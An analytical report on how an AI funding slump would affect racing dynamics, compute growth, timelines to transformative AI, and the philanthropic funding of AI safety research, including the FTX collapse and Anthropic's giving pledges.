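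Officials' willingness to step in would depend on how close they thought transformative AI was. The German army considered a nuclear weapon feasible but gave it up because it seemed too far off to matter. A slump caused by a loss of customers or by higher interest rates might not change how soon officials expected transformative AI, so they would still have a reason to help. If AI had stopped improving and this caused the slump, they could conclude that China was no closer than anyone else, and rivalry would give them much less reason to pay.

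### Imagined races

Rivalry might sustain AI funding even if the rival is not really racing. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Belfield and Ruhl warn that American experts have twice raced against an opponent who wasn't racing, once for the atomic bomb and once for the intercontinental missile. Both efforts brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. The Manhattan Project also helped the Soviet Union catch up, because Soviet spies could steal American work. Belfield and Ruhl fear that the same could happen with AI, and urge governments to find out what their rivals are doing before committing themselves.

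The wartime bomb project is a weaker example than the missile gap. Belfield and Ruhl think the nuclear scientists were right to act on what they knew in 1942. Fission had been discovered in Berlin, Germany had first-rate physicists, and a bomb in Hitler's hands could have lost the Allies the war. Spending less than 1 percent of the war's cost to guard against that was reasonable even if the chance was small. The better criticism is that the project's leaders did not reconsider once the danger had passed. The missile gap was less excusable because the army and navy had disputed the air force's alarming estimates at the time, and officials sidelined them.

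In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl pointed out that the United States and its allies led in chips, talent and important research. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have since released models that come close to the best American ones, so the commercial race is real. Whether China's government is making an all-out effort to reach transformative AI is a separate question. Its known spending is much less than that of American companies, and some of it supports uses such as factory automation that have little to do with AGI. A secret programme is possible, but one large enough to lead the world would need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide.

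Real races carry a different danger, which *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes with a simple model. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, $e$, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't care who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

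Suppose there are $n$ teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that gives up a little safety, $\varepsilon$, raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability $1/n$, it has made a disaster more likely, and this costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal, which gives

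$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or full safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity grows and as more teams join, and it rises if capability matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster when $\mu$ is 1, worked out from the model's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
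| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

The model implies that if rivalry attracts a funding boom that pays for five serious competitors instead of two, a disaster becomes more likely in both columns. A government that rescued several labs in a slump, or started a national project alongside them, would also raise the risk unless it merged them or got them to cooperate. The model can't show whether rivalry protects budgets, because each team's capability depends on luck and not on money.

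The second column seems to contradict Belfield and Ruhl, who want better intelligence about rivals, because two teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take more risks when they can see how close they are. But the model assumes that everyone is racing and only capabilities are uncertain. In 1944 and 1961, the Americans learned that their opponent had barely entered the race. A team with no opponent can't lose the race, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. Governments would therefore benefit most from knowing whether a rival has a serious programme at all, which they could learn, for instance, by watching its chip purchases and power use. They could be worse off knowing exactly how far ahead or behind the rival is.

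## How much would a fall in funding delay transformative AI?

A fall in AI funding can lengthen a timeline for two reasons. First, labs lose compute that they would have used to make progress. Second, the fall may be evidence that investors have learned transformative AI is further off than they thought. If inflation pushes up interest rates and neoclouds stop building, only the first reason applies. If several labs' new models turn out barely better than the old ones, timelines should lengthen even if a government replaces every dollar that investors withdraw.

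How much a crash counts as evidence about AI depends on why prices fell. The 2026 sell-off was weak evidence, because inflation, tariffs and an election also moved prices. Someone who follows AI research closely may already know what investors have just found out, and would then learn nothing new from the crash.

### An illustration

Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as labs have today. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and the wait is

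$$T = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln (4 \times 3)} \approx 2.8 \text{ years}$$

If a crash slowed the growth of compute to 1.5-fold a year, the wait would become 4.6 years, or 6.3 if progress in algorithms also slowed to twofold a year. But labs would probably keep receiving capacity already on order. The last two columns of the table assume that these deliveries keep compute growing at the old pace for two years. All the figures are illustrative, and the waits are in years.

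| Effective compute needed | No crash | Compute slows now | Both slow now | Compute slows after two years | Both slow after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 times | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 9.2 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 10.1 |

With the two-year lag, the crash doesn't delay the nearest milestone at all. It delays the middle one by six months to a year and the most distant one by 2.3 to 4.5 years.

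The long delays occur only if growth stays slow. If growth in compute and algorithmic progress both slow for three years and then return to their old pace, labs end up with one sixty-fourth of the effective compute they would have had. That gap equals 1.7 years of growth at the old pace, so every later milestone comes 1.7 years late.

With the same figures, a forecaster could mistakenly count the effect of slower compute growth twice. Suppose investors see that compute will grow more slowly, move their own forecast from 2.8 years to 4.6, and sell. A forecaster who treats their new forecast as evidence about the technology might conclude that the milestone needs about 90,000 times more effective compute, since that is what 4.6 years at the old pace would provide. If the forecaster then also allows for slower compute growth, the wait becomes 7.6 years. The last three years are double-counted,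 because slower compute growth was the only reason investors changed their forecast. To avoid this, a forecaster can first estimate how long the milestone would take if someone replaced the lost money, then add the delay from losing it.

### Capacity already on order

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that past investment has already determined much of the coming growth in compute. He thinks that if companies cut capital spending now, labs might not be affected for a couple of years. The lag depends on what companies stop buying, as these estimates from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* show.

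| What the money buys | Time until it is ready |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
| A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Two years may be an overestimate, because chips take the least time to deliver and account for much of the cost. A company in trouble could finish a building and leave it half empty. How much capacity is safe depends on contracts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The lenders pay in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and should have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, has promised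 to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. A fall in share prices shouldn't stop these deliveries, but it could stop the much larger deals that Broadcom and its partners hope to arrange in the same way, for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028.

Even after the orders run out, the world's stock of compute will grow as long as companies buy more compute than wears out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that a dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power each year. If spending had then stayed flat and no chips had worn out, the stock would still have grown by 87 percent in 2026, 60 percent in 2027 and 49 percent in 2028. If spending had instead halved in 2026 and then stayed flat, the stock would have grown by 43, 39 and 37 percent. The illustration's growth of 1.5 times a year is therefore roughly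 what would happen if spending stopped rising or fell by half, and growth would be slower if spending almost stopped.

Leading labs could also use a larger share of existing AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If weaker companies gave up their chips in a slump, a lab that still had money could rent those chips, perhaps cheaply, and keep adding computing power for some time even if companies built few new data centres.

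### A forecast of task length

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated the delay from slower compute growth in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They combined their finding that time horizons grow in proportion to compute with OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending up to 2030. In that projection, compute growth slows from about 2028, and they assumed the slower rate would continue.

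On the old trend, AI would complete tasks that take a person a month, with a 50 percent success rate, in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years, because AI would reach that level later and more of the wait would fall in the slow period. These delays result from a plan that OpenAI expected to carry out and don't assume a crash.

The forecast depends on how task length responds to compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. They estimated that with ten times as much compute, models can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, but it flattened somewhat for the largest models. If the flattening is real, the delays would be longer,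 with one-week tasks coming seven years late instead of two.

They also assumed that algorithms improve only as fast as labs add compute for experiments, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. Accounting for extra human researchers changes the result little. If staff numbers keep growing by 60 percent a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of task length by about 45 percent instead of 50. But the model still leaves out AI systems that speed up research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced this measure of task length, predicts a milder slowdown because developers short of compute would invest more in algorithms.

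### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Researchers disagree about whether that substitution would work. Labs need compute to test ideas, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports that the improvements which help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm.

More compute can also increase an existing algorithm's advantage over an older one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In a small training run, the transformer matched the LSTM's performance with 6.3 times less compute. In a run 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less. Each tenfold increase in compute thus multiplied the transformer's advantage by about 2.6. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms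 could therefore come from running a few old inventions at a larger scale, and that progress would slow if growth in compute did. But the experiments were small, and the result for modern models extrapolates the trend across five more tenfold increases in compute.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho finds this persuasive but incomplete. He thinks better data more easily explains why AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Companies now filter their training data carefully and produce some of it with other models. One early small model learned from a larger model's outputs and kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. A lab short of money could use this method to make its products cheaper, but it would still need the larger model first.

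The speed of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Ho's best guess for the recent rate, including gains from better data, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. If progress is tenfold a year and doesn't depend on compute, the 1,000-fold milestone takes 1.9 years, and slower compute growth delays it by eight months. If progress is threefold a year, the same slowdown delays it by almost two years.

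Economists describe the dispute with a formula for research output $Y$:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $K$ is compute for experiments and $L$ is research labour, and each equals 1 when a lab has as much as it planned for. If $\rho$ is 1, researchers can fully replace compute. The further $\rho$ falls below zero, the more a shortage of either holds back the research. A lab with all its researchers but only a tenth of its planned compute works at 55 percent of its planned speed if $\rho$ is 1, 28 percent if $\rho$ is −0.2, and 18 percent if $\rho$ is −1.

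*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers can replace compute. They can in the simpler of the paper's two versions of the model, but not in the one that accounts for the growing size of the experiments labs need to run.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson doubts that compute is such a strong constraint. With $\rho$ at −0.2, even unlimited AI researchers could speed up algorithmic progress only about thirtyfold, but he thinks the real limit could be much higher. A commenter on the essay points out that the formula is symmetrical, so it also limits how much extra compute can help a fixed number of researchers. Yet the compute available for AI experiments has varied by a factor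 of about 100 million, and one simple formula is hard to trust over that whole range. That problem matters less in a slump, when labs would have perhaps a half or a tenth of the compute they had planned for.

Better evidence would have to come from experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes that labs give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare their progress. A funding crash that left labs with all their researchers but fewer chips would be a cruder version of the same test.

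### Limits that money cannot lift

A fall in funding would not slow AI progress if something else already limits its pace. Suppose labs could pay for fourfold growth in compute, but chip factories and power companies can supply only 2.5-fold growth. If funding fell so that labs could pay for only threefold growth, they would still get as much compute as before.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Money alone can't quickly speed up this growth, because almost all leading AI chips come from one company's factories in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI, and a large data centre also needs a power supply that may take years to build. Epoch AI concluded in its August 2026 study of Anthropic's borrowing that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading labs.

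The Information's report on a panel with executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda instead describes capital as the main bottleneck. A gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and meeting one projection of 2030 demand would cost almost $7 trillion. Both views could be right, because neoclouds must borrow on their own credit while Anthropic has had guarantees from Broadcom and Google. But Epoch AI's study predates the credit squeeze on neoclouds, so finance may have become a tighter limit since.

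Compute growth may also slow without a crash. Investors prefer to see the returns from one expansion before paying for the next, and larger projects take longer to complete. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. On that estimate, a lab that would otherwise have owned a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 would get there around 2035. Political pressure or better planning could shorten the wait, and xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days.

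Another source of growth in training compute, longer training runs, is about to run out. It has provided about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, a limit that labs will reach around 2027. Labs could use more chips at once instead, if they can get them.

A forecaster who compares a funding crash with endless fourfold growth will therefore overstate the delay from the crash, because part of the slowdown would have happened anyway.

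### If AI does the research

AI systems that do research could make progress less dependent on new capital. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research still needs growing staff and compute to keep up its pace. If it could keep up its pace without them, a crash that only stopped labs from growing would delay transformative AI very little.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI systems improving their own software while compute stays constant. It assumes that half of recent progress came from compute and half from better software. If so, freezing compute would at first halve the pace of progress, though faster software research might later make up the loss.

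AI systems that do research need chips to run on and to test their ideas. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that compute may become a more important constraint as automation removes others. Automation would then save labs money on salaries and make each chip more valuable. A lab that lost access to chips would also lose some of its automated researchers.

A lab could still recover some of the lost time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab whose research speed doubles when its research compute quadruples. If that lab cut research compute by 40 percent, as in the earlier example, its research would slow by only 23 percent. In the same model, a lab that starts a year late can keep the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because its compute has quadrupled in the meantime. Using more than an eighth would let it start to catch up. In a general slump,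 though, compute would grow much more slowly and the lab would recover less.

A funding crash matters most if it comes before AI can do most AI research, because it would then also delay the automation of that research and any resulting speed-up.

### A modest delay or a long one

Todd expects a crash to cause only a modest delay. He notes that AI share prices can fall without investment falling much, and that new advances may have attracted more money by the time any cuts reach the labs. He accepts that AI would slow down a lot if investment fell sharply and stayed low, and he finds such a fall easier to imagine now that companies rely more on debt.

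Others expect a long delay if spending stops growing before transformative AI arrives. They argue that labs now reach many new levels of compute each year, any of which might be enough for transformative AI. Once growth slows, labs will reach fewer new levels each year, so each further year is less likely to bring it.

Suppose someone thinks that transformative AI needs at most ten more tenfold increases in effective compute, and that each is equally likely to be the one that suffices. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year is 11 percent. If growth slows to threefold a year, the chance falls to 5 percent. The table shows the effect of a funding crash today that slows growth after two years.

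| Growth after the first two years | Years until the chance reaches 50 percent | Years until it reaches 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Stays twelvefold | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Falls to threefold for three years, then recovers | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Falls to threefold permanently | 8.0 | 16.3 |

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether fast growth would return. People have warned before that it must end. In a 2020 talk, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Asya Bergal noted that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 11.5-fold a year, and calculated that higher spending alone could sustain this trend only until 2022. She was less sure that slower growth in compute would slow AI much. Growth did fall, to four- or fivefold a year, and AI kept improving quickly. This is some evidence against a long delay, but growth in a lasting slump would be far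 slower than fivefold a year.

Spending is also much closer to its limit now. If hyperscaler capex kept growing by 70 percent a year, it would pass a tenth of today's US GDP in 2029 and a quarter in 2031. Epoch AI argues that labs can keep quadrupling their compute beyond the next few years only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Without that growth, it still expects some progress, because chips will improve and labs can train new models with the compute they have. Spending would have room to recover after a crash in 2027, but a slowdown around 2030 would probably last unless AI was already transforming the economy.

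## What happens to AI safety funding when AI booms or crashes?

A crash that delayed transformative AI would give safety researchers more time but could cut much of their funding. These researchers try to keep AI systems doing what people intend and to stop anyone from using them to cause a catastrophe. Philanthropists, AI labs and governments all pay for this work, but only philanthropists publish enough figures to calculate a total.

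### Who pays for safety research

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 philanthropic funders, whose figures add up to about $570 million for AI safety in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are slightly too high, because some funders give through others. The table shows the amounts in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Where the money comes from |
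|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |
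| Eight others | 62 | 238 | Various |

Philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026 is a little less than the hyperscalers plan to spend on capital equipment in a single day. Some estimates put all AI spending in 2026 above $1 trillion, or about $540 for every philanthropic dollar given to safety, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

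Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, provides more than half of the philanthropic money. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. (The table's figure for 2025 covers more programmes.) In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is much less certain, because the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

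AI labs may spend more on safety than philanthropists do, but they don't publish totals. If Anthropic used 5 percent of its compute for safety research, the compute alone would cost about $2 billion a year. If a lab had to cut research, safety work that doesn't improve a product would be easy to cut. Labs can also cut safety work during a boom, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it disbanded its team for controlling superintelligent AI while investors were eager to fund the company.

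The government programmes that Manifund lists are small. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million, which AI companies and charities also contribute to. An American programme called AI Forge awards about $1.5 million per project.

### Why philanthropic money follows AI

Many of the largest donors made their fortunes in technology, and some own shares in AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But how much the nonprofit can give away still depends on what Anthropic is worth.

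Suppose a donor has $10 billion, half in AI shares and half in other shares, and gives away 5 percent a year. If the AI shares lose half their value and nothing else changes, the donor's wealth falls to $7.5 billion and yearly giving falls from $500 million to $375 million. Other shares usually fall in a crash too. If they lost 20 percent, giving would drop to $325 million.

New applicants would lose much more than existing grantees. If the donor had already promised $300 million of that year's money, the amount left for new grants would fall from $200 million to $25 million. Coefficient Giving has made several such promises, including more than $70 million over two years for the safety research group Redwood Research.

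The donor could also keep giving $500 million a year, which would be 7.7 percent of the remaining wealth. That makes sense for someone who thinks transformative AI is near, because money saved until afterwards can't help make its arrival safer.

The belief that transformative AI is near draws money into AI development, and it also increases safety funding directly. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster partly because many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and partly to prepare safety organisations for a wave of new donors. A crash that made transformative AI look distant would reduce both donors' wealth and their sense of urgency.

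Benjamin Todd warned in 2024 that an AI crash would hurt both the funding and the credibility of safety work. Donors' capital might halve, and organisations would have to cancel projects. People who had warned about powerful AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and they would find it harder to get laws passed for some years. Todd expected lower morale and hostile press coverage to make both problems worse.

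He didn't think this reaction would be rational. If AI share prices halved, he might lengthen his own timeline by a couple of years, but he would hardly change his view of how much money AI safety should get.

### The collapse of FTX

AI safety researchers lost a major funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up a charity, the FTX Future Fund, that February. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes.

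The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned the day before FTX went bankrupt, and many grantees never received money they had been promised. Some also had to give money back. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that had received FTX money, agreed to return about $27 million. In 2024, the bankruptcy administrators sold FTX's large stake in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

Other funders could not easily help, because technology shares were also falling. Meta's shares, an important part of Moskovitz's wealth, fell about 64 percent in 2022. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, but it also paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how selective to be.

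Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* describes the gap left by the Future Fund as partially filled. How much of it remained depends on whether later funding is compared with what the Future Fund committed or with what it aimed to spend. By 2024, Coefficient Giving was committing slightly more to AI safety alone than the Future Fund had committed to all its causes. But no philanthropic funder reached the Future Fund's upper target of $1 billion a year for such work until 2026.

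FTX is an imperfect precedent for an AI crash. Its customers' money was missing because of fraud, and Bankman-Fried's crime, rather than a failed forecast, damaged the reputation of the causes he supported. But the timing of its collapse shows that funding can fall as the need for it grows. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy, so safety organisations were short of money just as AI development sped up.

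### Pledges that rise and fall with share prices

Anthropic and its staff have since promised sums far larger than the Future Fund. Anthropic put 846.8 million of its shares, 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have also pledged shares, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. The seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity. The table shows the value of these promises in billions of dollars, based on share counts and estimates reported in Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) and share prices from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* and UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

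| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Employees' pledges and company match | Founders' pledges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low on 25 November) | 63 | 59 | 100 | 221 |
| $83 (offer price) | 70 | 66 | 112 | 249 |
| $121.04 (close on 3 December) | 102 | 97 | 163 | 363 |

In eight days the total rose by about $140 billion, more than 75 times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in all of 2026. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) calculated its figure from the last private share price in October. The founders' pledges were worth more than that even at the November low.

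The fall in share prices cost grantees little or nothing, because most of the money is in shares that can't be sold or donated yet. Many employees must wait until the spring of 2027 to sell or give away most of their shares, and the founders may have to wait until late that year. Grantees' funding will depend more on share prices then than on those of November 2026.

Whether donors follow through and what they fund could matter more than the price. The founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that the Public Benefit Fund has no legal duty to pay out a minimum each year because it is a company that Anthropic owns, not a foundation. The fund may also make payments to people whose jobs AI affects. If donors gave away 5 percent of the total each year and a tenth of that went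 to AI safety, the field would get $1.8 billion a year at the December price and $1.1 billion at the November low, both far more than it gets now.

Anthropic's fund could also amplify booms and slumps in giving. The board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund for every 50 percent rise in the company's value. If the starting point is the $83 offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at $124.50 a share, about 2 percent above the record price of early December. The fund would then be worth more than twice as much as at $83, although the share price would have risen by only half.

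The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is harder to value because OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly. Its 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025. At the $1.25 trillion valuation of OpenAI's latest funding round, the same percentage would be worth $325 billion, though new share issues have probably diluted it. If OpenAI's revenue stays flat, the stake could lose much of its value long before the foundation has given the money away.

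The new fortunes have so far had little effect on who funds AI safety. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large funders had all been in the field for years, according to the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Much of the boom in safety funding to date is due to older technology wealth and a greater sense of urgency.

### Mission hedging

Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy called mission hedging. They expect safety money to do the most good if AI advances quickly, and AI shares should be worth the most in that case.

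Suppose a donor has $1 billion and thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. If invested in AI shares, the money would grow to $2.2 billion if progress is fast and shrink to $0.4 billion if it is slow, for an average of $1.3 billion. If invested in other shares, it would grow to $1.3 billion either way. If a dollar does four times as much good when progress is fast, the donor would do 42 percent more good on average by holding AI shares, even though the average return is the same.

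The strategy fails if AI advances quickly but the shares fall. The donor then has $0.4 billion instead of $1.3 billion just when money is most useful. In this example, the donor should prefer other shares if the chance of such a fall, given fast progress, is above about 38 percent. The shares could fall this way if competition passes most of AI's value to customers, or if more expensive credit ruins the companies that own the data centres. The sell-off of late 2026 had more to do with debt, interest rates and politics than with AI systems becoming less capable.

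Mission hedging can also provide money too late. Organisations need time to hire and plan, and Coefficient Giving argues that resources are worth more to them now than in two years. A donor who waits for AI shares to triple may find that transformative AI arrives before anyone can spend the extra money well.

Owning AI shares also gives donors a reason to dislike successful safety campaigns. *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (Barreiro, 2026) reported that AI shares in Asia fell sharply in September 2026 after the heads of leading labs called for slower development. A perfectly disinterested donor would accept such a loss, because slower development would also make their money less urgently needed, but few people are that disinterested. Critics can reasonably ask whether a donor with billions in AI shares would fund a campaign to halt AI development.

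Some funders have given up part of the hedge to avoid this conflict. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they now normally donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation.

### Would a crash make stricter rules easier?

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an essay written when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, argues that a crash would be an opportunity to restrict AI labs, because they would be short of money to resist and journalists and the public would be angry about the waste. It agrees with Todd that people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI, so it recommends preparing a movement outside AI safety to unite groups with other complaints. Artists, privacy advocates and environmentalists could support rules that slow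 the labs without believing in transformative AI.

Several readers replied that a crash would not weaken the industry enough, because Google has plenty of money, Microsoft could absorb OpenAI, and people would keep using AI products. One added that a glut of data centres would make compute cheap. This worried the essay's writer, because the remaining researchers could use that compute to look for more efficient kinds of AI.

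A crash could also weaken the supporters of regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and might give less if its revenue fell. Philanthropists who pay for policy research would be poorer too.

In 2026, events happened partly in the opposite order, with the Democrats winning the election before the worst of the sell-off. Both NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) and Rahman's *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost* (2026) link falls in share prices to the prospect of stricter oversight of AI. Campaigners evidently didn't need a crash to win votes. But voters complained mainly about energy bills and the environment, which fits the essay's view that ordinary grievances attract more support than warnings about powerful AI.

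Past crashes led to new laws, mostly about finance. After the telecom bust and accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tightened the rules for company accounts in 2002. After the financial crisis of 2008, it tightened the rules for banks. An AI crash could similarly lead to limits on data-centre debt without any requirement to test dangerous models. If the crash also caused a recession, politicians might even relax the rules on AI companies to save jobs.
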